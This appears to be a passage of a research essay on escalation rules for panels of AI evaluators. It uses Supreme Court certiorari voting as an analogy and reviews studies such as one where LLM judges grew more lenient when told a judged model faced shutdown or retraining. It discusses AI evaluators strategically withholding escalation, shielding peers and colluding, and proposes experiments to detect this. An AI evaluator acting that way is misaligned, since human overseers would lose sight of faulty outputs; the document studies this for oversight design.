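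Three judges labelled every response safe or unsafe under four sets of instructions, for a total of 18,240 judgments. The baseline instructions said only that the judge was a helpful AI assistant. The other three each added a notice that low-scoring models would be retrained, that low-scoring models would be permanently shut down, or that high-scoring models would be deployed to millions of users. The table shows how often each judge flagged the borderline HarmBench responses as unsafe.

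| Judge | Baseline | Retraining | Shutdown | Deployment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-72B | 38.7% | 32.7% | 33.3% | 34.7% |
| DeepSeek-R1 (32B) | 33.1% | 26.0% | 30.8% | 23.3% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 38.7% | 32.7% | 33.3% | 31.3% |

DeepSeek-R1 showed the largest shift on the safety benchmarks, from 33.1% to 23.3%, which means it let through about three in ten of the borderline responses it would otherwise have flagged.

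Gupta and colleagues made 72 comparisons with the baseline across both safety benchmarks, one for each combination of judge, type of response, notice and benchmark. They report that 58 showed no change or more leniency, but their detailed tables give 56 (46 more lenient and 10 unchanged), with the other 16 stricter. Their significance test counts "no change" as leniency and treats the comparisons as independent, although each baseline figure appears in three of them.

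The overall shift toward leniency still holds despite these objections, but it comes mostly from one benchmark, HarmBench. There, 30 comparisons moved toward leniency and 3 toward strictness, with an average shift of about 2.7 percentage points. On WildGuard, 16 moved toward leniency and 13 toward strictness, and the average shift was less than half a percentage point.

### A disposition more than a calculation

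Gupta and colleagues predicted that the deployment notice would make judges stricter, since approving a harmful model would expose millions of people to it. But all three judges flagged fewer of the borderline HarmBench responses, although a judge weighing the harm to the public should have flagged more.

Two results count against another possible explanation, that the judges wanted the other model to do well. That motive would explain leniency under all three notices, which could spare the model retraining or shutdown, or get it deployed. But the threat of permanent shutdown should then have had more effect than the threat of retraining, and on these responses it had slightly less for all three judges, though for two of them the gap was a single response out of 150. A judge protecting the other model would also have overlooked refusals on MT-Bench, where refusing an ordinary question is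 a fault. The judges instead flagged them more often in all nine comparisons, although one rise was only 0.1 points and DeepSeek-R1's figures rest on about ten responses each.

The pattern looks more like a trained reaction to a certain kind of notice than a judgment about what would follow from the verdict. Gupta and colleagues suggest that training on human preferences may have taught the models to avoid conflict whenever an evaluation seems important. The consequences may also have had little to do with it, because each notice began with "IMPORTANT CONTEXT" and described an official programme, and there was no equally official-sounding control notice without consequences. AI judges do respond to labels that should not matter. In *The Silent Judge* (2025), GPT-4o's verdicts on one dataset shifted by 16 percentage points in favour of whichever response was labelled 2025 instead of 1950.

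Gupta and colleagues also looked for signs that the judges were aware of this bias. They could read the reasoning of only one judge, DeepSeek-R1, and searched 4,560 of its judgments for terms such as "retrain", "decommission", "millions of users" and "consequence". They found no matches and concluded that reading a judge's reasoning cannot reveal the bias.

A keyword search can't support such a strong conclusion. A judge could write that the decision was serious, or that the response deserved the benefit of the doubt, without using any word on the list. The search also found no matches at all, which suggests it may not have worked as intended. The list included common words like "production" and "permanently", which would probably appear occasionally in thousands of discussions of harmful requests, however the judge interpreted its instructions.

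The study's main limitation as evidence about panel evaluators is that it measured verdicts rather than escalation. If an "unsafe" verdict sends a response to a human, more lenient judges will escalate less even without a strategy. A strategic evaluator might consider a response unsafe but vote against a hearing because it expected the panel to call the response safe. The judges in this study and in the peer-preservation experiments did not have that choice.

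There is also some evidence that certain models consider consequences less than people do. In *Judge AI*, Posner (2026) gave GPT-4o an appeal from a war crimes tribunal that other researchers had given to 31 US federal judges and a group of law students. Like the students, the model applied the rules mechanically. GPT-4o is now an old model, and newer ones may differ. But an evaluator that decides this way would be unlikely to practice defensive non-escalation, because it would vote on whether the case met the criteria.

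### Can a model forecast a colleague's ruling?

Blandfort and Pawar (2026), in *Strangers to Themselves*, asked 12 models to predict how AI models behave, for example how often a model abandons a correct answer when a user pushes back. They compared the predictions with measured behaviour on nine tests, using a correlation where 1 means the situations were ranked perfectly and 0 means the ranking was no better than chance. When the models saw the exact test questions, their predictions about themselves scored 0.24 and their predictions about "capable AI agents in general" scored 0.28. A model's predictions about itself also matched other models' behaviour nearly as well as its own.

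Blandfort and Pawar conclude that models have a theory of how AI assistants behave but little knowledge of any particular one, including themselves. Such a theory might help a strategic evaluator predict what most colleagues would do, but spotting an opponent requires knowing where a colleague departs from the norm. Past records help only somewhat. When Claude Sonnet 4 read another model's record, its predictions scored 0.28, compared with 0.19 for models reading their own.

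These scores concern rates of behaviour across situations. Predicting a single ruling may be easier, at least for an evaluator whose colleagues usually agree with it, but such an evaluator has little reason to avoid a hearing.

Zhang and Sarkar (2026), in *Level-k Distinguishable Mechanisms for Evaluating Bounded Rationality in LLMs*, tested language models' forecasts of an opponent's next move. In one of their four games, two players each request an amount between 50 and 70 and receive it, and a player who requests exactly 2 less than the other also gets a large bonus. A player who expects a request of 70 should request 68, and one who expects 68 should request 66. Zhang and Sarkar either told a model how many steps ahead its opponent reasoned or let it infer this from 30 of the opponent's past moves.

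Given the description, three of the four models found the right move 71% to 93% of the time, depending on the game. Claude Sonnet 4.6 found it 41% to 54% of the time, and its errors usually came from stopping one step short. Given only the past moves, even when these were highly informative, the models' accuracy varied widely by game. The four models were right 80% to 91% of the time in the game just described, 55% to 66% in a second, 10% to 18% in a third and less than 3% in the last.

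An evaluator seldom has to reason ten steps ahead, as some of these trials required. If its colleagues rule sincerely, it only has to know what they think of the case. The models struggled most with predicting behaviour from a record of past behaviour, and an evaluator would have to do this on a panel where nobody tells it how the others lean. If roles were assigned openly, it would know much of this in advance.

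A strategic evaluator must also reason backward from the last step. Teo (2026), in *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games*, looked for this reasoning in a ten-round game where four players could pay into a shared pot. A player always gets back less from a contribution than it paid in, and in the last round there is no later cooperation to protect. Yet the largest model Teo tested, a 32-billion-parameter version of Qwen 2.5, kept contributing in the last round at all but one setting, even when told it was the last.

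Stronger models do better. Teo notes that the 25 models in Affonso (2026), *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, stopped cooperating in the last round of finite games. The models played competitive games similarly, but their cooperation rates ranged from 1.5% for GPT-5 Nano to 71.5% for Claude Opus 4.6. The developer explained more of this variation than size or reasoning ability did. Evaluators equally able to work out a strategy may therefore differ greatly in whether they use it.

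### Do models vote strategically?

Nobody appears to have published results on whether an AI evaluator votes against hearing a case because it expects to dislike the ruling. There is little evidence of strategic voting by AI models even in ordinary elections. Mousavi Davoudi, Gharagozlou and colleagues (2026), in *Do Large Language Model Voters Strategize?*, designed a test for it after finding no peer-reviewed study that had measured it in the way they wanted. They built 600 small elections with five voters each. A model receives a ranking of the candidates, the voting rule and the other four ballots, and a program checks which of the ballots it could cast would get it a better winner. In half of the elections, an insincere ballot would do so. So far they have published scores only for simple baselines, not for any language model. One baseline, a voter that picks ballots at random, improves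 the outcome in 22% of the elections where that is possible.

*Do Matching Mechanisms Work with LLM Agents?* (2026) provides better evidence that models adapt to a rule. In its experiment, agents ranked possible partners and a rule matched them. One rule, the Boston mechanism, favours agents that put a realistic choice first instead of their true favourite. Agents that misreported their preferences under this rule got better partners. Under two rules that leave nothing to gain from misreporting, the agents mostly told the truth. Misreporting could also help under a fourth rule, but the agents often misreported and ended up worse off. The agents fully knew one another's preferences, so the experiment shows that models can exploit a simple rule when they do not have to guess what others want.

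Other studies of groups are harder to interpret. In *NomicLaw* (2025), agents proposed legal rules and voted on them. Agents in single-model groups were more likely than those in mixed groups to vote for an agent that had voted for them in the previous round. This could be reciprocity, or copies of one model may like the same proposals. In *What Game-Theoretic Benchmarks Miss*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues ran GPT-5.4 agents in a resource-gathering simulation without mentioning deception or strategy. Deception appeared in 28.65% of messages between agents whose goals were fully aligned and 21.65% of messages between competing agents. If the agents had been deceiving others to win, we would expect more deception when they were competing.

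Wording can also outweigh any calculation of consequences. *Framing Effects in Independent-Agent Large Language Models* (2026) reports an experiment in which 82 models faced two logically equivalent versions of a dilemma whose outcome depends on how many agents choose the same option. A strategic voter should treat the two versions alike, but the models chose one option 4.3% of the time in the first and 68.8% of the time in the second.

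### An experiment to separate the three views

The missing experiment would not be hard to run. Take a panel of five that moderates posts, and let one member be the model under test. The researchers script the other four members, so they know how the panel would rule. The tested model reads a post, gives its own verdict of "permit" or "prohibit", and then votes on whether the panel should hear the case. The post and the written criteria for escalation stay the same throughout. Only three facts change:

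- The likely ruling. The model sees a record in which most of its colleagues usually prohibit such posts, or one in which they usually permit them. Both records show the same accuracy.
- The default outcome. If nobody hears the case, the post gets a warning label or stays up without one. In a third version, the post gets the same label, but because a colleague on the panel has already decided that it should.
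- The escalation rule. One colleague has already voted to escalate. If the rule requires two votes, the tested model decides whether there is a hearing. If it requires one, there will be a hearing anyway.

Suppose the tested model values a ruling of "prohibit" at 1, a warning label at 0.6 and a ruling of "permit" at 0. If the post would get the label without a hearing, a strategic model should escalate when the record implies an 80% chance of winning, because a hearing is then worth 0.8. It should hold back when the chance is 20%, because a hearing is then worth only 0.2. But if the post would otherwise stay up without a label, which is worth 0 to this model, it should escalate in both cases. The forecast should therefore affect its decision only when the default is tolerable.

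| What changes | Strategic view | Non-strategic view | Collusion view |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colleagues turn against the model's preferred ruling | Escalates less, if the default is tolerable | No change | No change, unless the ruling would expose a colleague |
| The default becomes the model's worst outcome | Escalates whatever the forecast | May escalate more, but equally for both forecasts | No clear change |
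| The default becomes a colleague's own decision | No change | No change | Escalates less |
| The case will be heard anyway | Forecast stops mattering | No change | May stay silent, if the colleague can see its vote |

Even if the model is not acting strategically, it may escalate more when the post would stay up unlabelled, because a mistake then does more harm. Researchers could use the model's other answers to check whether it is applying a threshold. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (2026) reports that stronger models' decisions come closer to following a threshold in a belief that an observer can infer from their responses.

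If evaluators escalate less when a colleague has set the default, the cause could be either collusion or a shared disposition. To tell these apart, the researchers would also need to run repeated rounds in which they replace the partner.

The experiment's obvious weakness is that news about colleagues may change what the model thinks of the post. Guerra, Qu and Hu (2026), in *The Judge is Part of the Experiment*, had six judges rate identical answers with and without seeing what other people had said about the question. One judge gave higher ratings when those people were right and lower ratings when they were wrong, four did the opposite, and one hardly moved on the main benchmark. In an example from *Grounded but Not Immune* (2026), a judge confirmed for itself that a database transfer had moved all 200 rows, but a false warning from an earlier "expert" check still cut its score from 0.99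 to 0.70. The tested model should therefore give its verdict before it learns anything about its colleagues, and again afterwards. If the two verdicts differ, a change in its vote on escalation is weak evidence of strategy.

The researchers should also measure the forecast, because a model that ignores the record has not received the treatment. *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision* (2026) offers a method in which one model predicts another's answer and is scored on the probability it assigned to the actual answer. Asking the model whether it would hold back a case for strategic reasons would be much less useful. Blandfort and Pawar found that models rated their own harmful behaviour about 15 percentage points lower than that of AI agents in general.

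Each condition needs several wordings, because the phrasing of the threshold dilemma mattered so much, and repeated runs, because single verdicts are unstable. *Behind Aggregate Scores* (2026) raises the as yet untested possibility that verdicts change most between runs in contested cases. The researchers would need about 390 independent votes per condition for an 80% chance of detecting a fall in escalation from 50% to 40%, and roughly twice as many to show that the fall occurs under one default and not the other. A dozen conditions would require fewer judgments than Gupta and colleagues collected.

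The experiment should separate preferences that come from the prompt from those that come from training. In one arm, the prompt should give the model a preference, for example by telling it to get such posts prohibited. In another, the model should receive only the moderation rules. If the forecast affects the model's decisions only in the first arm, models can hold cases back strategically but do not do so without being given a preference. An operator could then largely avoid the problem by not telling evaluators which outcome to favor. An effect in the second arm would be more worrying, because the preference would have come from training and the operator might not know which outcome the model favored.

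Even then, the model might be acting to prevent a mistake rather than to get its preferred ruling. To find out, the researchers could use posts with a known correct ruling and assign the model a preference that is correct for some posts and wrong for others. If the model is acting to get its preferred ruling, it will hold back a post when it predicts that its colleagues will rule correctly against that preference. It will instead escalate that post, and hold back the ones its colleagues are likely to get wrong, if it is acting only to get correct rulings.

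## How the number of votes needed changes the room for blocking a case

An evaluator can keep a case from a hearing by withholding its vote only if the rest of the panel supplies too few votes to escalate it. The number of votes required therefore affects how often one evaluator can block a case. No rule removes this problem entirely. Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues restate the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem, which says that under any deterministic voting rule with at least three possible outcomes, either one voter dictates the result or some voter can sometimes gain by voting insincerely. A panel that can permit, prohibit or leave the default in place has three outcomes, so its designer can only change how often such situations arise.

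### Why four votes are enough

The Rule of Four stops the Court's majority from choosing every case itself. Justice Brennan, whom Palmer and colleagues quote, explained that when five justices want to deny review, the rule gives the other four "an opportunity to change at least one mind." Justice Stevens thought it made the Court more likely to hear an unpopular litigant or issue. In a 1984 memo, Brennan and William Rehnquist made a more practical argument that there is little to lose in hearing a case that four justices feel strongly about, because justices spend little time on each petition and may vote to deny for reasons they never state.

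The rule of four also reflects how little the Court commits to when it grants review. According to the Federal Judicial Center's *The Supreme Court's Rule of Four*, Justice Willis Van Devanter told Congress that a grant meant only "probable cause for a full consideration" of the case. *The Rise and Fall of the Self-Regulatory Court* describes the rule as tipping the Court toward taking close cases.

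The number of votes needed to grant a hearing has varied in practice. Van Devanter said three were sometimes enough. By the early 1970s, some justices were casting "join-three" votes, which counted as a fourth vote if three colleagues wanted the case and as a denial otherwise. By Palmer and colleagues' count, 17% of the cases decided in the 1984 and 1985 terms got their hearing this way. A stay of execution requires five votes.

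A minority's right to a hearing is also worth little if the majority can cancel the hearing. The Court sometimes accepts a case and later dismisses it on the ground that it should not have accepted it. Justice William O. Douglas objected in 1952 that five justices could use this power to override the four who had voted to hear a case, and argued that only justices who had voted for the hearing should be able to cancel it. The same problem would arise on an AI panel that let two evaluators escalate a case but let the other three close it without a ruling.

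### Counting the cases that a losing side can block

Palmer and colleagues asked how often a defensive denial could succeed under different rules. Their model has three outcomes, which a justice can rank in six ways. These six rankings fall into three groups.

| Rankings, best outcome first | What the justice wants | Assumed share |
|---|---|---|
| Deny, affirm, reverse; or deny, reverse, affirm | No hearing | 75% |
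| Affirm, deny, reverse; or reverse, deny, affirm | One particular ruling, but a denial sooner than a loss | 24% |
| Affirm, reverse, deny; or reverse, affirm, deny | An answer, whichever way it goes | 1% |

The 75% comes from the share of petitions that the Court drops without discussion. The 1% comes from the share of discussed cases in which at least four outside briefs urged the Court to grant review, Palmer and colleagues' measure of public importance. The 24% is the remainder.

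Under the Rule of Four, a defensive denial can succeed if four conditions hold:

- At least four justices put a ruling first, so sincere voting would produce a hearing.
- At least five prefer the same ruling, which shows who would lose.
- Between one and four justices want the losing ruling most but would accept a denial to avoid a loss.
- Without those justices, fewer than four votes for a hearing remain.

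These conditions reduce to a short formula. Call the supporters of a hearing who would rather have a denial than lose the *reluctant* supporters, and let *l* be their number. Let *s* be the number of other supporters, who either expect to win or want an answer regardless. If a hearing takes *k* votes, the reluctant supporters can block it when

*s* < *k* ≤ *s* + *l*.

In Palmer and colleagues' worked case, four justices want a hearing, one to reverse and three to affirm, but each would rather have the case denied a hearing than lose it. The other five want no hearing, though if they had to rule, four would affirm and one would reverse. If all nine vote sincerely, the four votes are enough to grant a hearing, and the Court affirms by seven to two. The justice who wants a hearing in order to reverse can foresee this and vote to deny. That leaves only three votes for a hearing, too few for the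 Court to take the case.

In this example, *s* is 3 and *l* is 1, so the tactic works only when *k* is 4. If three votes were enough, the three justices who want to affirm could get a hearing on their own. If five were required, the Court would deny the case even if everyone voted sincerely. A Rule of Five therefore prevents the defensive denial, but the justices who want a hearing still don't get one.

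Across all possible combinations of rankings, Palmer and colleagues found that a block could succeed in 11.6% of cases under a Rule of One, 25.1% under a Rule of Two, 23.7% under a Rule of Three, 12.7% under the Rule of Four and 4.3% under a Rule of Five. They concluded that the Rule of Four substantially limits defensive denials, and that justices who wanted to limit them further would do better to require a majority at both stages.

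### A higher bar mostly removes hearings

Those percentages are shares of all petitions, including the many that would fail anyway. Palmer and colleagues do not calculate how many of the cases that would otherwise get a hearing could be blocked, but their assumptions make it possible to work this out.

Each justice puts a ruling first with probability 0.24 + 0.01 = 0.25, independently of the others. The chance that at least four of the nine do so is 1 minus the chances of zero, one, two and three:

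1 − (0.75⁹ + 9 × 0.25 × 0.75⁸ + 36 × 0.25² × 0.75⁷ + 84 × 0.25³ × 0.75⁶)
= 1 − (0.075 + 0.225 + 0.300 + 0.234) = 0.166.

Sincere voting would therefore produce a hearing in 16.6% of cases. A block is possible in 12.7% of cases, so the losing side could stop about 77% of the hearings (12.7/16.6). The last three columns below show the same calculation for the other rules.

| Votes needed | Cases open to blocking | Cases with enough sincere votes | Share of those hearings open to blocking | Cases heard even if every block succeeds |
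|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11.6% | 92.5% | 13% | 80.9% |
| 2 | 25.1% | 70.0% | 36% | 44.9% |
| 3 | 23.7% | 39.9% | 59% | 16.2% |
| 4 | 12.7% | 16.6% | 77% | 3.9% |
| 5 | 4.3% | 4.9% | 88% | 0.6% |

Raising the requirement from four votes to five removes about 8 blocking opportunities per 100 cases, but it also removes about 12 hearings. The remaining hearings are more exposed to blocking, which weakens the case for majority rule as a remedy for it. Stevens had a better argument for five votes. He argued that the Court had too many cases and that a higher bar would reduce them.

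Palmer and colleagues tested their results with five other mixes of rankings but kept the 75% fixed, so the share of sincere hearings never changed. In all five, the share open to blocking still rises with each extra vote required. The mix matters more than the voting rule. When 24% of rankings want an answer either way and only 1% would accept a denial to avoid losing, opportunities for blocking under the Rule of Four fall from 12.7% of cases to 0.7%, or about 4% of hearings.

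The fixed 75% is also the weakest part of the model. It describes petitions, but the model applies it to each justice independently. All nine justices would then rank denial first in only 0.75⁹, or 7.5%, of cases, whereas the real Court denies the vast majority unanimously.

Suppose instead that all nine justices regard the same 75% of petitions as hopeless. On the rest, each justice independently wants a hearing half the time and is equally likely to favour either ruling. A justice who wants a hearing would still rather see the petition denied than lose the case. Blocks are then possible in 11.1% of all petitions under the Rule of Four and 10.1% under a Rule of Five. Requiring the fifth vote barely reduces the share of all petitions where a block is possible, and it raises the share of hearings open to blocking from 60% to 80%.

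All these figures describe opportunities. They say nothing about how often a justice would notice one or use it.

### Copies and rival blocs

Both versions of the model still assume that justices who disagree do so independently. Palmer and colleagues acknowledge that Justices Ruth Bader Ginsburg and Sonia Sotomayor voted together in 83.8% of fully argued cases in the 2016 term. They reply that each justice makes up her own mind, and that two justices picked at random from the Court's history could agree or disagree. But the votes of justices who decide separately can still be statistically correlated, and that correlation changes the count.

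AI panels could leave less room for blocking than courts do, or more. Nine identical copies would all vote the same way, so there would be no losing side and no blocking. But suppose a designer builds nine evaluators from two models, with five that favour permitting disputed posts and four that favour prohibiting them. The members of each bloc vote together and prefer the default to losing. Each bloc wants a hearing in a quarter of cases, independently of the other.

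| Votes needed | Cases heard if all vote sincerely | Cases open to blocking | Share of hearings open to blocking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 4 | 43.8% | 18.8% | 43% |
| 5 | 25.0% | 0% | 0% |
| 6 to 9 | 6.3% | 6.3% | 100% |

If four or fewer votes are needed, the smaller bloc can obtain a hearing by itself, but it can stay silent because it knows it would lose. If five are needed, it cannot block a case by staying silent, because only the larger bloc has enough votes to obtain a hearing. Majority rule therefore eliminates blocking on this panel, although it did not when the voters were independent. It does so by giving five evaluators complete control of the agenda, which the Rule of Four is meant to prevent. If more than five votes are needed, each bloc needs the other's votes, so the bloc that expects to lose can always refuse.

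Changing a panel's members can change which cases it hears, even when the voting rule stays the same. Sasso and Judd (2020), in *Case Selection and Supreme Court Pivots*, model a court on which no justice votes to hear a case she will lose. Under the Rule of Four, the fourth most liberal and fourth most conservative justices cast the decisive votes. If one of them becomes more extreme, the Court hears a wider range of cases and decides them by narrower margins. But if a justice who is already more extreme than these two moves further out, the Court may hear fewer cases, because the likely ruling shifts too far for the decisive justice to want it. Similarly, replacing an AI evaluator whose vote never decided whether a case was escalated could change which cases a panel hears, provided the other evaluators forecast how the replacement would affect the ruling.

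### Why a majority might keep the rule

Five justices could abolish the Rule of Four at any time, so it is odd that they keep it. Lax (2003), in *Certiorari and Compliance in the Judicial Hierarchy*, offers an explanation based on a formal model in which the rule increases the majority's power by making lower courts more likely to follow the Supreme Court's doctrine.

For example, suppose a lower-court judge gains 1 from departing from the doctrine if the decision stands, and loses 4 if the Supreme Court reverses it. The judge should comply once the chance of reversal exceeds 20%. If that chance is 15% when a hearing requires five votes and 25% when it requires four, the judge should comply only under the four-vote rule. The majority still controls the ruling, so it benefits from the extra hearings that a minority might request.

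Lax also finds that justices have a reason to hide their true preferences, because even slight uncertainty about those preferences can make lower courts more cautious.

For an AI panel, this argument matters only if the system under evaluation responds to the chance of review, for instance because its training penalises outputs that a reviewer rejects. In that case, requiring few votes to escalate would do some good even in cases that are never escalated. Routine blocking would weaken this effect, because the system would learn that certain kinds of output never reach a reviewer.

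### How unanimity can distort the ruling

The number of votes needed for a ruling can also change how people vote. Feddersen and Pesendorfer (1998) showed this for juries that must be unanimous to convict. As *Information Comparison of Order Statistics, with Applications to Auctions and Voting* (2026) explains, a juror's vote changes the verdict only if all the others vote to convict. In that case, the others' votes are evidence of guilt that may outweigh the juror's own doubts, so a juror who reasons this way may vote to convict anyway. When several jurors do this, a unanimous verdict no longer reflects separate judgments, and requiring unanimity can lead to more convictions of innocent people, even though the rule is meant to protect them.

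The panel in *Vibe Coding on Trial* also has a one-vote escalation rule. Database code passes only if the panel approves it unanimously, and a single objection sends it to a human.

Suppose five such judges are each right 80% of the time, and half of all programs are faulty. If one judge thinks a program is faulty, its objection makes a difference only if the other four approve. Each honest, independent verdict shifts the odds by a factor of 0.8/0.2 = 4, so four approvals against one objection make the odds 4⁴/4 = 64 to 1 that the program is fine, which leaves only about a 1.5% chance of a fault. If missing a fault is ten times as bad as holding a review, escalating is worthwhile only when the chance of a fault is above 10%, so the judge should not escalate.

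This judge has no preferred ruling and wants only to avoid errors and needless reviews, yet the most generous escalation rule leads a lone dissenter not to object. The argument also depends on the judges being independent. If the other four are copies that always agree, their approvals count as one, so the odds are even and the judge should object.

Theorists have disputed how general the problem is. Coughlan, in *In Defense of Unanimous Jury Verdicts*, argues that the earlier models leave out mistrials and communication between jurors, and that unanimity performs much better once they are included. *Information Comparison* cites Duggan and Martinelli (2001), whose model lets the strength of the evidence vary. In that model, large unanimous juries reach the right verdict if and only if some jurors can receive arbitrarily strong evidence of innocence. A juror with such evidence will not set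 it aside just because the others disagree.

People sometimes vote as Feddersen and Pesendorfer predicted. In *An Experimental Study of Jury Decision Rules*, groups of three or six faced a problem like a jury's. When the vote had to be unanimous, a large fraction of participants voted for the equivalent of conviction even though their private information pointed the other way. The theory explained individual votes well but was less accurate about group decisions.

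The judges in *Vibe Coding on Trial* had little opportunity to reason like this, because each saw only the request, the database structure and the code, and gave its verdict alone. Keeping evaluators unaware of the escalation rule and of one another's votes is an easy way to limit such reasoning.

### What each rule costs an AI panel

A designer also has to consider how many cases the reviewer can handle. Suppose a panel of five sees 1,000 cases, of which 100 deserve review. Each evaluator independently votes to escalate 60% of the deserving cases and 10% of the others.

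| Votes needed out of five | Total reviews | Deserving cases escalated | Deserving cases escalated if one evaluator never votes to escalate |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 468 | 99 | 97 |
| Two (minority) | 165 | 91 | 82 |
| Three (majority) | 76 | 68 | 48 |
| Five (unanimity) | 8 | 8 | 0 |

Cases are hardest to block under a one-vote rule, but about four in five of the reviews it triggers are unnecessary, and one evaluator that always votes to escalate would send up all 1,000 cases. Unanimity gives every evaluator a veto. The two-vote rule finds most of the deserving cases with about a third as many reviews as the one-vote rule. Majority rule needs half as many reviews as the two-vote rule but misses 32 deserving cases, or 52 if one evaluator stays silent.

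These differences depend on the evaluators being independent. Five identical copies of one evaluator would send up the same 150 cases under every rule and miss 40 of the deserving ones.

The number of votes required can change how many cases a panel sends up. In *One note in three* (2026), a study of AI systems that write up medical appointments, two models from different families reviewed 5,898 possible errors in the notes. Each had instructions to reject a finding if it reasonably could. Both upheld 423 findings and they split on another 812, so requiring one vote instead of two would raise the number sent up from 423 to 1,235. A tiebreak upheld 195 of the split findings. A two-vote rule would therefore have excluded nearly a third of the 618 findings that the study eventually accepted.

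Unanimity was even more restrictive in *Privacy Washing* (2026), which used three models to look for contradictions in companies' privacy policies. On one collection of policies, the panel confirmed 32 contradictions by majority but only 12 unanimously. Nobody had established whether the other 20 were real, so the stricter rule may have removed false alarms as well as real contradictions.

*Vibe Coding on Trial* tested every combination of six judges on 492 database queries. Each added judge was another chance to object. Some judges working alone accepted more than 60% of the faulty queries. Panels of four or five accepted far fewer, but they also rejected more of the correct ones, all of which go to a human. The choice of judges still mattered at every panel size.

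*Beyond Consensus* (Jain, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) provides the closest AI counterpart to a minority rule. In the study, 14 models checked feedback that AI systems had written on students' faulty programs. The models approved more than 96% of the valid feedback but typically caught less than a quarter of the invalid feedback. A majority vote caught 19.2% of the invalid feedback. When four votes out of 14 were enough to reject an item, the panel caught 30.9% and still approved 95.5% of the valid feedback. Its largest error in estimating how often a system's feedback was valid fell from 4.8% to 2.8%. Jain and colleagues chose the threshold of four using human labels, so a different task might need a different number.

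The panel rejected items instead of escalating them, but the same votes could send items to a person. About 7.5% of the feedback was invalid, or 75 of every 1,000 items. The four-vote rule would send a person about 65 of those 1,000 items, including 23 of the invalid ones, and miss the other 52. Lowering the threshold helped, but most votes were missing because the checkers had detected no problem.

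Majority voting also has advantages when evaluators make different mistakes. In a content moderation study, *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* (2026), a majority vote of three models found more violations than single models and raised fewer false alarms. A designer may therefore prefer a majority if random error is the main concern, or a lower threshold if the concern is blocking.

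Adding neutral evaluators can also limit blocking. By the formula above, a losing side cannot stop a hearing once *s* reaches *k*. Suppose two evaluators represent free expression, two represent safety, and escalation takes two votes. If the only pair that favours hearing a case expects to lose, it can block the hearing by withholding its votes. Two more evaluators that favour a clear answer, whichever side wins, could supply both votes, as long as they recognise that the case deserves a hearing.

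## What outsiders can infer from escalated and unescalated cases

The counts in the previous section require knowing how every voter ranks the outcomes. An outsider usually sees only which cases were escalated and how they were decided, along with a much longer list of cases that were not escalated. Justices and scholars have disagreed for decades about what to infer from the cases the Supreme Court declines to hear.

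### What a denial of certiorari means

The Court's standard explanation of what a denial means comes from *Maryland v. Baltimore Radio Show* (1950). Maryland's highest court had reversed contempt convictions over broadcasts about a murder suspect, and the Supreme Court declined the state's request to review that decision. As Rothe recounts in *Appeal and Error*, Justice Felix Frankfurter wrote that denying a petition shows only that "fewer than four members of the Court thought it should be granted." The petition may have come too late, the record may be unclear, or the justices may want other courts to consider the question first. Two justices can reject the same petition for different reasons, and the Court could not explain every denial because it was turning away more than 1,100 petitions a year.

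The law professor Peter Linzer disputed this in *The Meaning of Certiorari Denials* (1979). According to *SCOTUS's Shadiest Shadow Docket* (McDonald, 2021), he argued that denials reveal more about the justices' view of the ruling below than the Court admits. An opinion in the Supreme Court's *Davis v. Jacobs* lends him some support, since it defends the practice of simply denying certiorari once the Court has found no merit in a petitioner's claim. Such denials do reflect a view of the merits, but outsiders can't tell which ones they are.

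Justices also leave alone rulings they think are wrong. McDonald cites *Bovat v. Vermont* (2020), in which Justice Neil Gorsuch, joined by Justices Sonia Sotomayor and Elena Kagan, wrote that Vermont's supreme court had misapplied the Fourth Amendment by allowing evidence police gathered by looking through a garage window. Gorsuch thought the mistake was probably isolated and did not need the Court's review.

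A denial of review can also be strategic. Lazarus reports that Frankfurter thought several colleagues commonly voted against hearing cases that deserved review because they expected to lose. One justice told Perry about a lecture in which Frankfurter described petitions that four justices had wanted to grant but let fail because they were convinced they would lose after full argument. They waited for another case instead.

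The lecture is consistent with the 1950 opinion. A justice who expects to lose doesn't think the Court should grant the petition, even if the question deserves an answer. Frankfurter's formula is true of every denial because it covers every motive, so outsiders can't use it to tell one motive from another.

### How much a denial should change one's mind

A ruling is "wrong" here if the Supreme Court would reverse it after a full hearing. A denial is evidence about whether a ruling is wrong unless the Court is equally likely to deny petitions against right and wrong rulings. It probably isn't, since the justices tend to pick cases they want to reverse. Kastellec and Lax (2008), in *Case Selection and the Study of Judicial Politics*, put the reversal rate for cases the Court heard in the twentieth century at around 60%.

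A denial can still carry very little information about whether the Court would have reversed the ruling. By McDonald's rounded figures, the Court denied 6,400 petitions and granted 90 in the term that began in October 2018. Suppose that 6,500 petitions arrive, and that the Court would reverse 20% of the rulings, or 1,300, if it heard them all, but it hears only 90 and reverses 54. It would have reversed 1,246 of the 6,410 it denies, so a denial lowers the estimated chance of reversal only from 20% to 19.4%.

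Frankfurter's advice is close to right for an ordinary petition, whatever the justices' motives. They deny nearly 99 in 100 petitions, so a denial is weak evidence of whether a petition was good.

Linzer's argument is stronger for petitions that the justices discuss. Suppose they discuss 180, would reverse in half of them, and hear 90, of which they again reverse 54. Among the 90 they turn down, they would have reversed in 36, or 40%. A denial after discussion therefore lowers the estimated chance that the justices would reverse from 50% to 40%. But the discuss list is private, so an outsider rarely knows whether a denied petition was discussed.

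### The same question for an AI panel

Outsiders can infer more from an unescalated case when the AI panel escalates most bad cases than when it escalates few. Suppose 10% of the outputs a panel receives are bad, meaning they have a fault that deserves review. A sincere panel escalates 80% of the bad cases and 5% of the good ones. Out of 1,000 cases, it escalates 80 bad ones and 45 good ones, or 12.5% of the total. The remaining 875 cases include 20 bad ones, or 2.3%.

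Now suppose the panel withholds half of the bad cases it would have escalated. It escalates 40 bad cases and 45 good ones, so its escalation rate falls to 8.5%. Of the 915 unescalated cases, 60 are bad, or 6.6%. An outsider who assumed the panel was sincere would underestimate that share by a factor of almost three.

Bayes' rule gives the same result in odds. The odds that a case is bad start at 1 to 9. A sincere panel leaves 20% of bad cases and 95% of good ones unescalated, so when it doesn't escalate a case, those odds are multiplied by 0.20/0.95, or about 0.21. The withholding panel leaves 60% of bad cases unescalated, so the odds fall less, to 0.60/0.95, or about 0.63, of their starting value. Non-escalation by this panel still lowers the odds, and would fail to do so only if the panel escalated bad cases no more often than good ones.

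The fall in the escalation rate might seem to give the withholding panel away. But several honest panels would produce the same rate.

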